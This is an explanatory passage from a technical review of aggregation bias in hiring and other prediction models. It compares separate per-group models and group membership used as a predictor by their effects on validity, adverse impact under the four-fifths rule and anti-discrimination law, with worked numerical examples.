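# Separate Models per Group and Protected Attributes as Predictors: Effects on Validity, Adverse Impact and Legality

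## Aggregation bias, the proposed remedies and the claim made for them

Aggregation bias is the error a prediction model makes when it applies one formula to several groups of people, but the relation between the inputs and the outcome differs by group. It can affect any model that predicts how people will do in a job, at college or under medical treatment. Two simple remedies are to fit a separate model for each group or to include group membership as an input to a single model. Researchers have credited both with making predictions more accurate and narrowing the gaps between groups' selection rates. In hiring, where the groups are usually defined by race or sex, anti-discrimination law in the United States and Europe probably forbids both remedies.

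### How a prediction model selects people

An employer with more applicants than jobs has to predict how well each applicant would perform. Predictors are the things the employer can observe, such as test scores, interview ratings and years of experience. The criterion is the outcome it wants to predict, such as a supervisor's rating after a year or, in college admissions, a student's grades. To build a model, the employer takes people for whom it has both, often current employees, and uses a statistical procedure to find the weights with which the predictors best reproduce the criterion. The simplest model is a straight line, such as predicted performance = a + b × test score. The employer then uses the formula to score each new applicant and hires those whose score reaches a cutoff.

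Machine-learning models follow the same steps but replace the straight line with a more flexible function. *Whither Bias Goes, I Will Go* (Hickman, Huynh and colleagues, 2024) classifies any scheme that derives its weights from observed outcomes, including ordinary regression, as supervised machine learning. Aggregation bias can therefore arise both in a weighted questionnaire about applicants' backgrounds and in a neural network that grades interviews.

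The usual choice in hiring is a pooled model, which is one model fitted to all groups together and applied to everyone in the same way. It is normally also group-blind, meaning that it does not receive a person's group when scoring them.

### One score with two meanings

The term "aggregation bias" in this sense comes from machine learning. In *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, Suresh and Guttag (2019) identify six sources of harm from models, classified by the step at which each enters. Aggregation bias comes from building a single model for groups with different conditional distributions, p(Y|X), where X is the predictors and Y is the criterion. This is the distribution of outcomes among people with the same predictor values. If it differs between groups, no single function of X can be right for all of them.

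Their example is HbA1c, a blood measure that doctors use to diagnose and monitor diabetes. Studies suggest that HbA1c levels differ in complex ways across ethnic groups and between the sexes, and the complications of diabetes also differ across ethnic groups. The same reading can therefore indicate different risks in two patients, so a single model that predicts complications from it is unlikely to be the best model for any group, even when the groups are equally represented in the data. Hickman and colleagues give a similar example from employment, where an employer might use how committed employees say they feel to predict who will quit. A 1995 study suggests that commitment may be less related to quitting among women than among men. A pooled model would then give too much weight to women's answers or too little to men's.

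Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that average job performance equals 20 + 0.6 × test score in group A and 40 + 0.3 × test score in group B, and that both groups have the same distribution of test scores. Among people who score 80 on the test, job performance then averages 68 in A and 64 in B. If the groups are equally large, a single line fitted to the pooled data is 30 + 0.45 × test score. It predicts 66 for everyone who scores 80, which is two points too low for A and two points too high for B. If A makes up nine-tenths of the data, the prediction becomes 67.6, which is only 0.4 points too low for A but 3.6 points too high for B. Suresh and Guttag describe both outcomes: a pooled model may be optimal for no group, or it may fit the dominant group.

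People often confuse the problem in the second case with a shortage of data on group B, which Suresh and Guttag call representation bias. A model learns less reliably about groups with few examples in the data, and more examples fix that. In the invented case, more data on B would only change how the error is divided, from 3.6 points for B and 0.4 for A to two points for each. The two problems can also occur separately. According to an article from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, a group can be scarce in the data without getting worse predictions if the relation between inputs and outcome is similar across groups. The same article notes that where the inputs themselves differ visibly by group, as chest x-rays of men and women do, a flexible model can in principle learn the right relation for each group without the group label. In practice it often does not, because the usual training methods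 bias it towards the majority.

Biased outcome labels are another problem, and neither more data nor separate models will fix them. Suresh and Guttag describe two hypothetical co-workers. One finds that her smile detector misses more smiles on women's faces, and it improves after she collects more pictures of women. The other has a model that predicts job candidates' suitability from human ratings and rarely favors women. Collecting more data on women doesn't improve his model, because the ratings were a poor measure of actual qualification and the new data have the same flaw.

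Separate models can reproduce bias in the ratings used to train them. Suppose supervisors rate every woman five points below her true performance. A model fitted only to women would learn that penalty and include it in its predictions. Predictions for the whole workforce would then match the supervisors' ratings more closely, but women's scores would fall. A reported improvement in accuracy is therefore only as reliable as the criterion used to measure it.

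### Validity and adverse impact

Personnel psychologists judge a selection procedure particularly by its validity and its adverse impact. Validity is how well the scores predict the criterion. It is usually given as a correlation, where 0 means that the scores carry no linear information about later performance and 1 means that they predict it perfectly. Adverse impact is a substantially lower selection rate for one group than for another. It is usually measured by the adverse impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. The US Code of Federal Regulations (2010) sets the threshold at four-fifths, or 0.8, which is known as the "four-fifths rule".

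San José State University's *"4/5 Rule" Example* describes an employer that selects 40 of 100 male applicants and 30 of 50 female applicants. The employer selects more men than women, but the selection rates are 0.40 for men and 0.60 for women. Their ratio is 0.67, below the four-fifths threshold, so the procedure fails the rule, with men as the disadvantaged group. Four-fifths of the women's rate is 0.48, so the employer would have had to select 48 men to pass.

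When numbers are small, a single hiring decision can change the ratio greatly. If an employer hires half of the men who apply and two of five women, the ratio is 0.8. If it hires only one of the five women, the ratio drops to 0.4. Hickman and colleagues warn of this sensitivity and mention tests of statistical significance as the other common way to establish adverse impact.

Validity and adverse impact can vary independently. A test may predict performance well and still pass one group at a much lower rate, because the groups differ on average in what the test measures. So under the professional standards in the field, Hickman and colleagues report, unequal outcomes are a reason to look harder for bias but not proof of it. A lottery, by contrast, has no validity but also no adverse impact in the long run.

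Under American law, an employer can be liable for disparate treatment or disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected attribute, a characteristic such as race or sex whose use in decisions the law restricts. An employer is liable for disparate impact when a neutral practice causes adverse impact, unless the employer can prove that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. A model that uses race to reduce adverse impact may therefore lower an employer's risk of disparate-impact liability while creating a risk of disparate-treatment liability.

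The four-fifths rule may soon be rescinded. It is part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures of 1978, and in June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that these guidelines adopt an unconstitutional reading of the statute. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the statute, plans to rescind them, with a projected date of January 2027. According to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), disparate-impact liability would survive because it rests on the statute, not the guidelines. Researchers can still use the ratio as a measure even if the guidelines are rescinded.

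### The two remedies

When the relation between predictors and outcome differs by group, the obvious remedy is to use a separate model for each group. The employer fits one model to the data of group A and another to the data of group B, and scores each applicant with the model for that applicant's group. In the invented example, this recovers the two true lines and eliminates the average errors at a test score of 80.

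The alternative keeps a single model and adds group membership to its predictors. In a linear regression the formula becomes a + b × test score + c × group, where "group" is 1 for members of B and 0 for everyone else. The new term shifts the prediction by the same c points for every member of B, which is enough when the two groups' lines are parallel. In the invented example they are not, so the model also needs a term that multiplies group by test score to let the slopes differ. With both terms, the single regression gives the same predictions as two separate ones. A group-aware model is any model whose score for a person depends on group membership, by either method.

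Removing group membership from the inputs, the most familiar way to try to make a model fair, does not reduce aggregation bias. Suresh and Guttag say this of methods that make predictions independently of group. They favor models designed to treat groups differently, including multitask learning, in which the models for several groups share part of what they learn. They also mention transforming the predictors so that the same value means the same thing in every group, then fitting one model to the result. Hickman and colleagues point out that the common transformations of this kind require knowing each applicant's group at the time of scoring, so in hiring they face the same legal objection as separate models.

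### The claim, and what it rests on

Hickman and colleagues make the claim for these remedies in a review accepted by the *Journal of Applied Psychology*. They wanted to tell organizational psychologists which of the many techniques from computer science work and which are legal in hiring. Their search found 3,321 potentially relevant articles, and they kept the 328 that define a measure of fairness or that propose or test a way to reduce bias. The great majority of techniques applied during model training change what the model optimizes, so that it is trained for both accuracy and some measure of fairness. A second, much simpler class of these techniques is aimed specifically at aggregation bias and consists of training a separate model for each group or using group membership as a predictor.

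The review states of this class that "such approaches can improve validity and reduce adverse impact". It also calls them likely illegal for personnel selection in the United States, Europe and other places that outlaw disparate treatment, but suggests them for other purposes, such as improving retention. In a footnote, the reviewers note that the legal scholar Deborah Hellman has argued that separate models could be lawful in the United States, but they "strongly disagree".

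Together, the two statements imply that the law forces employers to use models that predict worse and exclude more people from disadvantaged groups. The review comes close to saying this elsewhere, where it states that a single model will be suboptimal for both validity and fairness if relations differ between groups, even when the law requires one.

The review offers little evidence for the empirical half of the claim. It cites only a 2018 study of college admissions by Kleinberg and colleagues, which can show that the result is possible but not that it is usual, or that it occurs in employment, where predictors and criteria are different. The criterion in that study was college grades, which Suresh and Guttag use as their example of a label that captures only part of what makes a student successful. Aggregation bias also arises only where the relation between predictors and performance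 differs between groups. The review reports that personnel psychologists have traditionally thought such differences rare, particularly differences in steepness, though newer work disputes this.

The first questions are therefore whether group-aware models predict better at all, by how much, and whether the gain holds for people outside the data used to build them. Even if predictions improve on average, they may not improve for every group. In one medical example from *When Personalization Harms Performance* (2022), adding sex and age group to a model cut its overall error from 20.4% to 19.4% but raised it for women over 60 and men under 30.

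The effect on adverse impact is even harder to predict, because more accurate models can increase or reduce it. In the invented example, both groups have the same test scores, so the pooled model selects them at the same rate whatever the cutoff. If the employer switches to separate models and hires everyone with a predicted performance of at least 66, members of A need about 77 on the test and members of B about 87, so the more accurate models create adverse impact against B. With a cutoff of 50, members of A need 50 and members of B need 33, which puts A at a disadvantage. If B had scored lower on the test, the cutoff of 50 could have narrowed an existing gap, as claimed. Data are needed to determine which of these cases resembles real applicants, tests and jobs.

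## Theory: how much accuracy is gained and who gets selected

An employer with unlimited data would know the average outcome for every combination of predictor values and group. For that employer, a group-aware model would never predict worse than a group-blind one and would usually predict better. Whether it would also reduce adverse impact depends on how the groups differ. With limited data, estimation error can make separate models predict worse than a pooled one.

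### The gain in accuracy

Let G be a person's group, with X for the predictors and Y for the criterion as before. E[Y|X] is the average of Y among everyone with the same X, and E[Y|X,G] is the average among those who also belong to the same group. These averages have the smallest mean squared error (the average squared difference between prediction and outcome) of any predictions made without and with group membership, respectively.

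The group-aware prediction cannot be worse than the group-blind one, because a model that receives group membership can ignore it. Liang, Lu and Mu (2021), in *Algorithm Design*, cite several proofs that the extra information never harms a designer who controls the algorithm. They add that this may not hold when one party regulates the inputs and another chooses the algorithm. A regulator who wants similar error rates across groups may then have reason to withhold group membership from a company that cares only about accuracy.

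The size of the gain follows from comparing people who share the same X. The group-aware model predicts each group's own average for them, while the blind model has to predict one number for all, and the best number is their overall average. The blind model's extra squared error for a member of a group is therefore the squared distance between that group's average and the overall average. Averaged over the people with that X, this is the variance of the group averages. Averaging again over all values of X gives

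gain in mean squared error = E[Var(E[Y|X,G] | X)].

With two groups, A and B, the formula becomes E[q(1 − q)d²], where q is the share of people with a given X who belong to B, and d is the difference between the groups' average outcomes at that X. Validity rises whenever the gain is above zero, because the squared correlation between these best predictions and Y equals 1 − (mean squared error)/Var(Y).

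If d is zero everywhere, group membership adds nothing, however much the groups differ in their average test scores. The other factor, q(1 − q), is largest when both groups are equally common at a given X and zero when only one group occurs there. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2020) also conclude in *To Split or Not to Split*, for several measures of error, that separate models help most when the groups have similar predictor values but different relations between predictors and outcome. When the groups' predictor values don't overlap at all, the gain is zero, because a flexible blind model can learn each group's relation within that group's range of values. Linear regression can't do this, so an employer that uses it may still benefit from knowing the group.

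Wang and colleagues also show that with unlimited data and no restriction on the form of the model, separate models harm no group's average accuracy. The medical model described earlier, whose errors rose for women over 60 when it was given sex and age, must therefore have had too little data or too rigid a form. An overall average can hide the benefit to a small group, though. Measured in absolute error, the average gain cannot exceed the smaller group's share of the population multiplied by the average size of d among its members. If that group makes up 5% of applicants, the pooled model's predictions for it can be very inaccurate even though switching to separate models would barely change the overall average. Wang and colleagues therefore judge models mainly by their accuracy for the group they predict worst.

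Diabetes screening is a real case in which d is not zero. In *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) used survey data on 18,000 American adults to predict diabetes from age and body mass index, with and without race and ethnicity. The blind model underestimated the risk of Asian, Black and Hispanic patients and overestimated that of White patients. It gave a hypothetical 30-year-old Asian patient a risk of 1.15%, when the actual rate among Asian patients with that score was close to 2%. The researchers assume that screening is worthwhile above a risk of 1.5%, so the blind model would have wrongly left this patient unscreened. They estimate that under the blind model nearly 14% of Asian patients would miss a worthwhile screening, and about 9% of White patients would receive one that was not worthwhile.

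Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, turn this into a theorem about decisions. No group-blind rule makes the best decisions if group-aware risk varies among people to whom the blind model assigns the same risk, and some people have risks close to the cutoff. The first condition is the main one and resembles the gain formula. They note that the loss from using a blind rule is not always as large as one might expect.

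### The sign rule for adverse impact

The gain formula squares d, so the gain is the same whether the blind model underpredicts or overpredicts group B's performance, but adverse impact depends on the sign of d. Suppose an employer has one test and a fixed number of jobs, and hires the applicants with the highest predicted performance, which sets a single cutoff on the model's predictions. Under the blind model, everyone needs the same test score, as long as predicted performance rises with the score. Under the group-aware model, each group needs the test score at which its own prediction line reaches the cutoff.

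B then needs a lower test score than A if B's line lies above A's at the score that A needs, that is, if

intercept difference + slope difference × A's passing score > 0,

where both differences are B's value minus A's. Because the number of jobs is fixed, one group's passing score can fall only if the other's rises. A positive sum therefore means that the switch to the group-aware model raises B's selection rate and lowers A's, and a negative sum means the reverse. When the lines are parallel, the slope difference is zero and only the intercept difference counts. The switch then helps B if the blind model underpredicted its performance and hurts B if the blind model overpredicted it.

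Suppose that 80% of applicants belong to group A and 20% to group B. Test scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups and a mean of 0 in A and −0.5 in B. Performance equals 0.5 × test score + c + random noise and has a variance of 1 within each group. The constant c is 0 for A. The employer hires the top 20% of all applicants.

The blind model selects everyone who scores above 0.76 on the test, which is 22.4% of A and 10.4% of B, an adverse impact ratio of 0.46. If c is also 0 for B, the group-aware model makes the same predictions, and the adverse impact comes entirely from the difference in test scores.

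If c is +0.2 for B, its members perform better than members of A with the same score. The group-aware model lowers B's passing score to 0.42 and raises A's to 0.82. It selects 17.8% of B and 20.5% of A, and the ratio rises to 0.87, which satisfies the four-fifths rule. If c is −0.2, the passing scores are 1.12 for B and 0.72 for A. The model then selects 5.3% of B and 23.7% of A, and the ratio drops to 0.22. The table gives these results and those for a difference in slopes.

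| Difference between the groups | Validity, blind → aware | Adverse impact ratio, blind → aware | Passing test score under the aware model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (c = 0) | 0.507 → 0.507 | 0.46 → 0.46 | A 0.76, B 0.76 |
| B underpredicted (c = +0.2) | 0.494 → 0.500 | 0.46 → 0.87 | A 0.82, B 0.42 |
| B overpredicted (c = −0.2) | 0.517 → 0.523 | 0.46 → 0.22 | A 0.72, B 1.12 |
| Slope 0.6 in A and 0.2 in B, equal test scores | 0.520 → 0.544 | 1.00 → 0.08 | A 0.69, B 2.07 |

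In both intercept cases, mean squared error falls from 0.756 to 0.750 and validity rises by 0.006. The average performance of those hired rises by less than 0.01 standard deviations. An employer would hardly notice these gains, but the adverse impact ratio nearly doubles in one case and halves in the other.

This imbalance also appears with other numbers, because the accuracy gain depends on the square of c, while the passing scores move roughly in proportion to c. With c at +0.1, the gain is only a quarter as large, but the ratio still rises from 0.46 to 0.64. A small gain in validity is therefore not evidence that switching to a group-aware model would leave selection rates unchanged.

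With one test and straight regression lines, the gain can come only from changing how members of A rank against members of B. In both intercept cases, the correlation between predictions and performance within each group is 0.5 before and after the switch, because adding a constant to every prediction in a group does not change the order of its members.

### Calculations for employment tests

Aguinis and Smith (2007), in *Understanding the Impact of Test Validity and Bias on Selection Errors*, worked out similar cases for employment tests, also assuming normal distributions and straight regression lines. In one scenario, the minority group averages 92.8 on a test of mental ability and the majority 100, both with a standard deviation of 10. At the same test score, minority employees receive performance ratings 0.39 points lower on a five-point scale, a pattern of overprediction that Aguinis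 and Smith call common for such tests. If the employer requires a predicted rating of 3 and uses one line for everyone, the ratio of the minority's selection rate to the majority's is 0.67. With a separate line for each group, their formulas give a ratio of 0.37, because the minority's passing score rises from 92 to 98 and the majority's falls from 92 to 90.

They also present a case in which group-specific lines reduce adverse impact. It uses the same groups as before but assumes a different common line. For required ratings below 2.5, the ratio is higher with the group-specific lines. They conclude that the legal ban on such lines sometimes makes adverse impact worse.

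Two problems weaken this case. The assumed common line has a slope of 0.104, about twice the slope of 0.054 given earlier for a regression on these two groups pooled. The ratio also improves because almost everyone is hired. At a required rating of 2, 89% of all applicants pass under the common line and 99% pass under the group-specific lines, while the ratio rises from 0.83 to 0.93. If the group-specific lines had to pass the same 89%, the ratio would fall to 0.64, as the sign rule implies for a group that the common line overpredicts.

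### Where intercept differences come from

Measurement error can produce an intercept difference even when ability affects performance identically in both groups. Suppose a test measures ability imperfectly and group B has lower average ability. Some people with high scores were lucky on the day, so the best estimate of a person's ability lies between their score and their group's average. For two people with the same score, that estimate is lower for the member of B. *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* (2019) shows that a regression with group membership as a predictor therefore gives it more weight as measurement error increases.

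With one test, the intercept difference c equals the effect of ability on performance times the share of score variance that is noise times the difference in average ability. If noise accounts for 20% of the score variance in the worked example, c is about −0.06 for B, and the group-aware model lowers the ratio from 0.46 to 0.37. A more reliable test would shrink both c and the gain from using group membership.

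Unequal preparation pushes c in the opposite direction. Liang and colleagues describe a test on which students from richer families score higher at every level of ability because they have better access to coaching. If noise is small, a poorer student is likely to be more able than a richer student with the same score. A pooled model would then underpredict the poorer group, and a group-aware model would select more of its members. Data are needed to determine which effect is larger for a given test and job, and the answer may differ between pairs of groups.

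### Why a flatter slope keeps a group out of the top ranks

In the last case in the table, both groups have the same distribution of test scores (mean 0, standard deviation 1) and the same mean and variance of performance. They differ only in how steeply performance rises with the test score, with a slope of 0.6 in A and 0.2 in B. An employer using the blind model, which has a slope of 0.52 for everyone, hires the top 20% of each group, so the ratio of B's hiring rate to A's is 1.0. With the group-aware model, the employer hires 24.5% of A but only 1.9% of B, and the ratio falls to 0.08.

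A flatter slope pulls predictions towards the group's average. The standard deviation of predicted performance is 0.6 in A and only 0.2 in B. To be among the top 20%, an applicant needs a predicted performance of about 0.41. A member of A reaches this with a test score of 0.69, while a member of B needs 2.07. The proportion of excellent workers is the same in both groups, and a perfect predictor would select 20% of each. But the test barely distinguishes B's excellent workers from its poor ones, so the accurate prediction for nearly all of them is close to average.

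The group-aware model improves accuracy more for B than for A, yet B is the group that loses jobs, with its selection rate falling by nine-tenths. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) shows that a group's extra squared error under a common linear model is the squared gap between the common coefficients and the group's own, weighted by how its predictors vary. The common slope of 0.52 is off by 0.08 for A and by 0.32 for B, which gives extra errors of 0.0064 and 0.1024. The group-aware model removes both extra errors, so B's error falls by sixteen times as much as A's.

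The effect reverses when the employer hires most applicants. If it hires the top 80% instead, the group-aware model accepts 98% of B and 75% of A, because few members of B have predictions low enough to be rejected. A now fails the four-fifths rule. If the employer hires exactly half of the applicants, the model accepts both groups at the same rate.

Differences in reliability can also reverse which group is admitted at a higher rate. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) considers two groups with equal true quality, one of which has noisier scores. If the evaluator uses raw scores and the passing score is above average, the noisier group has a higher admission rate because more of its members pass by luck. If the evaluator corrects for this by shrinking each score towards the mean according to its reliability, the noisier group has a lower admission rate when the passing score is high.

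In another scenario from Aguinis and Smith, the groups differ in intercept, the minority's regression line is flatter, and minority test scores vary more widely. With a required rating of 3.91, 12.2% of the minority and 15.3% of the majority pass under the common line, a ratio of 0.80. Their figures imply that about 1% of the minority and 20.6% of the majority would pass under group-specific lines, a ratio of about 0.05. They included the scenario to illustrate the method, and note that researchers do not typically report such a combination.

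A flat slope may mean only that the employer is using the wrong test for that group. For instance, Liang and colleagues cite a 2004 study that found that SAT scores predicted college grades better for high-income students than for low-income students. Knowing that students are low-income does not help distinguish among them, but another predictor might.

With several predictors, separate models can change the weights within each group as well as how applicants from different groups rank against each other. Suppose two equally large groups, A and B, take two uncorrelated tests and have the same distribution of scores on both. The first test predicts performance only in A and the second only in B, each with a slope of 0.5. The best group-blind model gives both tests a weight of 0.25 and has a validity of 0.35. Separate models use only the test that predicts performance in each group, which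 raises validity to 0.50. The adverse impact ratio is 1.0 with either approach.

If group B scored lower on the first test, the blind model would penalize its members for a score unrelated to their performance, and separate models would remove that penalty. This is the most favorable case for the claim that separate models both raise validity and reduce adverse impact. It requires that the groups differ in which tests predict performance, and that B score lower on the tests that don't predict performance for its members.

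### Changing the prediction and changing the cutoff

An employer can also reduce adverse impact without changing the model, by setting a different cutoff for each group. When c is 0 for both groups, group membership adds nothing to the predictions, and hiring the top 20% overall gives a ratio of 0.46. If the employer instead hires the top 20% of each group, A's passing score becomes 0.84 and B's 0.34, and the ratio rises to 1.0. Validity remains 0.507 because the predictions are the same. The average performance of the people hired falls slightly, from 0.66 to 0.65 standard deviations above A's mean.

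Both interventions can give A and B different passing scores on the test, but they differ in the predicted performance of the last person hired from each group. A group-aware model with a single cutoff makes this equal across groups. With the cutoffs just described, it is 0.42 for A and only 0.17 for B. When the blind model overpredicts B's performance, B needs a higher test score than A under the group-aware model, but a lower one under cutoffs that equalize selection rates.

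The diabetes data show this conflict. Corbett-Davies and colleagues find that, at a risk cutoff of 1.5%, a model that includes race selects 81% of Asian Americans and 69% of White Americans for screening. To screen 75% of both groups, a clinic would have to raise the cutoff to 2.2% for Asian patients and lower it to 1% for White patients. Under the race-blind model, the nominal cutoff of 1.5% works like a cutoff of 3% for Asian patients and 1% for White patients. Equalizing the screening rates would therefore undo much of the group-aware model's correction.

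They consider the equal-rate cutoffs harmful in this case, because a clinic can screen everyone who would benefit and each patient's best decision depends only on that patient's risk. They treat college admissions differently because places are limited and people disagree about how to weigh academic preparation against diversity. Hiring is closer to admissions in this respect, so a lower cutoff for one group is a choice between goals and not simply a mistake.

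Employers could instead try to remove the gap from the predictions. *Hiding a Gap Does Not Close It* (2026) derives the smallest increase in squared error that this requires if the model may not use group membership. This increase is large when the information that predicts the outcome also identifies the group. In the worked example, a single test score both predicts the outcome and identifies the group, so a model without access to group membership could equalize the groups' average predictions only by losing nearly all of its accuracy. Even then, the selection rates might differ, because groups with the same average prediction can have different proportions of people above a cutoff.

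Hickman and colleagues distinguish group-specific cutoffs from separate models because employers apply cutoffs to a model's output after training. The theorem in Kleinberg and colleagues' college-admissions study combines group-aware predictions with group-specific cutoffs. When a study changes both, a fall in adverse impact may come entirely from the cutoffs. To isolate the model's effect, researchers need to compare the group-blind and group-aware versions with one cutoff for all groups and the same number of people selected.

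## Theory: ways to build a group-aware model and the data each needs

An employer with limited data has to decide how much of its model to let differ between groups. Letting more of the model differ can remove more kinds of misfit, but it also requires estimating more from each group's own records.

### From a group indicator to separate models

A group-blind linear model has the form

ŷ = a + b·x,

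where ŷ is predicted performance, x is a person's list of predictor values and b·x is their weighted sum. The smallest step away from it is a group indicator, which adds a constant c_g for each group g:

ŷ = a + c_g + b·x.

A group indicator is enough only when the groups' regression lines are parallel. If performance rises half as steeply with the test score in one group as in the other, the indicator makes that group's predictions right on average but still overpredicts its high scorers and underpredicts its low scorers.

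A group indicator needs little data. *Representation Matters* (Rolf, Worledge and colleagues, 2021) shows that when two groups have the same slopes, the expected squared error for group g is σ²(1 + 1/n_g + O(k/n)). Here σ² is the variance of the noise, n_g is the number of group members in the data, n is the total number of people, k is the number of predictors, and O(k/n) is a term roughly proportional to k/n. Everyone's records help to estimate the slopes, and only the group's constant depends on its own members' records.

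Interactions between group and predictors let the slopes differ as well:

ŷ = a + c_g + (b + s_g)·x.

The employer can fix s_g at zero for most predictors and let it vary for a few. In the earlier example of commitment and quitting, one interaction would be enough to give women's and men's answers different weights. But the employer has to know which slopes differ. If it tries every interaction and keeps those that look large in its sample, some will look large only by chance.

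Separate models give each group its own intercept and all its own slopes:

ŷ = a_g + b_g·x.

In ordinary regression, fitting a separate model for each group is the same as including every interaction between group and the other predictors. Some other types of model allow further differences, such as decision trees that use different predictors for each group. Separate models can account for any difference between groups that the chosen type of model can represent. They don't help if that type is wrong for everyone, as when the employer fits a straight line to a curved relationship, or if the predictors carry little information about the members of one group.

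Neural networks offer a compromise. A network first converts raw inputs, such as an interview transcript, into a list of features h(x), and its final layer then weights those features. All groups can share the features while each has its own final layer:

ŷ = a_g + w_g·h(x).

*Pretraining and the Lasso* (Craig, Pilanci and colleagues, 2024) describes the same idea in image recognition. To tell cats from dogs with only 500 pictures, a developer can take a network trained on over a million images of a thousand kinds of object, freeze everything but the top layers and refit those. Refitting the top layers for each group corrects differences in how the features relate to performance. It can't restore information that the shared features leave out, which is a risk for a group with few examples in the data used to learn those features.

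A model does not always need examples from a group during fine-tuning to be accurate for that group. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned image and text classifiers on datasets of fixed size, varying one group's share from 0% to 100%. A chest x-ray model was equally accurate for old patients whether its training data included many of them or none. A skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when its training data included none from that source. Accuracy for a group depended more on the group's share of the data when the network's features already separated the groups more before fine-tuning.

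In one extreme case, the features have the same distribution in both groups among people with the same yes-or-no outcome. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of the outcome at any given feature values then differ between the groups only by a constant. A group indicator would capture that difference, and separate final layers would only add estimation error.

### What a blind model recovers from correlated predictors

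A flexible blind model needs no group label, as noted earlier, when the groups' predictor values don't overlap. When they overlap partly, it can still recover some of what the label would add. With unlimited data, the best blind prediction is

E[Y|x] = Σ_g P(g|x) · E[Y|x,g],

an average of the groups' own predictions, weighted by how likely each group is given the predictors. If the predictors nearly identify a person's group, this is close to that group's own prediction. The gain from adding the label is q(1 − q)d², as before. When the two groups are equally likely, this is 0.25d². When the predictors identify the group with 95% certainty, it is 0.0475d², about a fifth as much. An employer that scores whole résumés may therefore gain less from a group label than one that uses a single test.

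Wang and colleagues use an example with one predictor to show how much a blind model's flexibility matters. One group has a low average on the predictor, and the outcome is positive for everyone above that average. The other group has a high average, and the outcome is positive for everyone below it. A blind rule with a single threshold is wrong for at least half of one group. If the groups are far enough apart, a blind rule that accepts everyone between the two averages is right for nearly everyone.

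They found signs of the same effect in 40 public datasets, where they compared separate models with the blind model that did best for its worst-predicted group. Separate models gained little wherever the two groups' best models were nearly the same. In two datasets, the groups had similar predictor values but different best models, and separate models brought large gains in both. Where the groups differed in both predictor values and best models, separate logistic regressions always brought a noticeable gain, but separate decision trees sometimes brought little.

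The groups in this experiment were often not demographic, because the researchers defined them by the first two-valued variable in each dataset. Each group had at least 8,000 people, so the experiment provides little evidence about small samples. The results still suggest that a comparison between linear models can overstate what an employer with a more flexible model would gain.

A flexible blind model can also produce some of the same changes in selection rates. If a rigid model overpredicts outcomes for group B, a flexible one can lower the scores of people whose other characteristics resemble those of group B, without receiving the group label.

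### Systematic error against sampling error

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split each group's expected error into three parts:

error_g = noise_g + bias_g + variance_g.

Noise is the error that would remain even with the best possible prediction from the available predictors. Bias, in this statistical sense, is the gap between that best prediction and the model's average prediction over many possible training samples. Variance is how much the model's predictions change from one training sample to another. The three terms simply add up for squared error, but they need extra weights for misclassification.

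Each part has a different remedy. A group-aware model reduces bias but usually increases variance. Adding people to the data reduces variance. Only better predictors reduce noise, so a separate model would not make a test informative for the flat-slope group described earlier. Chen and colleagues also prove that if noise differs between groups, equalizing their expected errors requires new information or a deliberate increase in bias or variance.

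They applied this analysis to census records, using a group-blind model to predict which people earned over $50,000. The model missed high earners more often among women than among men, and that gap shrank by 40% when the training data grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people. In a separate analysis of managers, the model missed 41% of high-earning women and 16% of high-earning men. Chen and colleagues suggest that the available variables may explain pay better for male managers than for female managers, in which case the data would need more detailed job categories. In preliminary tests, they also fitted separate classifiers for women and men, and error rates rose for both groups because each classifier had fewer people to learn from.

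The worked example in which the blind model underpredicts B (c = +0.2) shows how much data a group-aware model needs. The blind model's misfit adds about 0.024 to B's squared error, and the noise variance is 0.75. Each coefficient the employer estimates from B's n_B members adds about 0.75/n_B to that error. If the sampling error in the shared part of the model is negligible, an indicator improves predictions for B once the data contain about 31 of its members. A separate line needs about 65 because it has two coefficients.

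With ten predictors and the same misfit, the indicator still needs about 31 members of B, but a separate model needs about 350 because it has eleven coefficients. If c is 0.1, the misfit is a quarter as large and these numbers roughly quadruple, to about 125 and 1,400. An employer can therefore have enough data to correct an intercept but far too little to fit a separate model.

Wang and colleagues derive more general bounds, for classifiers, on the benefit of separate models. The bounds include an uncertainty term of roughly √(D/min n_g), where D measures the model's flexibility and min n_g is the size of the smaller group. Halving this term takes about four times as many people from that group. The exact expression is too loose for planning a study. For a linear classifier with ten predictors and 1,000 people per group, it is about 1.8 at 95% confidence, while the error cannot exceed 1.

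### When the separate model catches up

Cousins, Kumar and Venkatasubramanian (2024), in *To Pool or Not To Pool*, compared pooled and separate models in a simulation. Three groups made up 75%, 20% and 5% of the data, and a logistic regression predicted a yes-or-no outcome from 15 predictors. Every predictor had a true weight of 0.3 in the largest group, 0.1 in the middle group and 0.2 in the smallest. The researchers fitted both kinds of model to samples of increasing size, repeated this seven times and measured the error on 20,000 new people per group.

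The pooled models almost always predicted better for both minorities. For the 5% group, the separate model predicted better only in the largest sample, which had 32,768 people, about 1,638 of them from that group. Few employers have that many people from one minority group in the same job.

This number is not a general threshold, because larger differences between the groups would have favored separate models sooner. Cousins and colleagues wanted to test a theory of why pooling helps minorities, so they chose groups similar enough for it to help. Their theory is that a model that must also fit the other groups has less freedom to fit chance patterns in a small group.

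The simulation also leaves out the intermediate forms. All 15 weights are equal within each group, so the three true models rank any set of people in the same order and differ only in how strongly the outcome depends on the predictors. One extra slope per group, applied to the pooled score, could correct for this difference with far less data than 15 new weights would need.

Experiments on real data also show that the value of other groups' records varies. Rolf and colleagues approximate a group's error as

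error_g ≈ σ_g² n_g^(−p) + τ_g² n^(−q) + δ_g.

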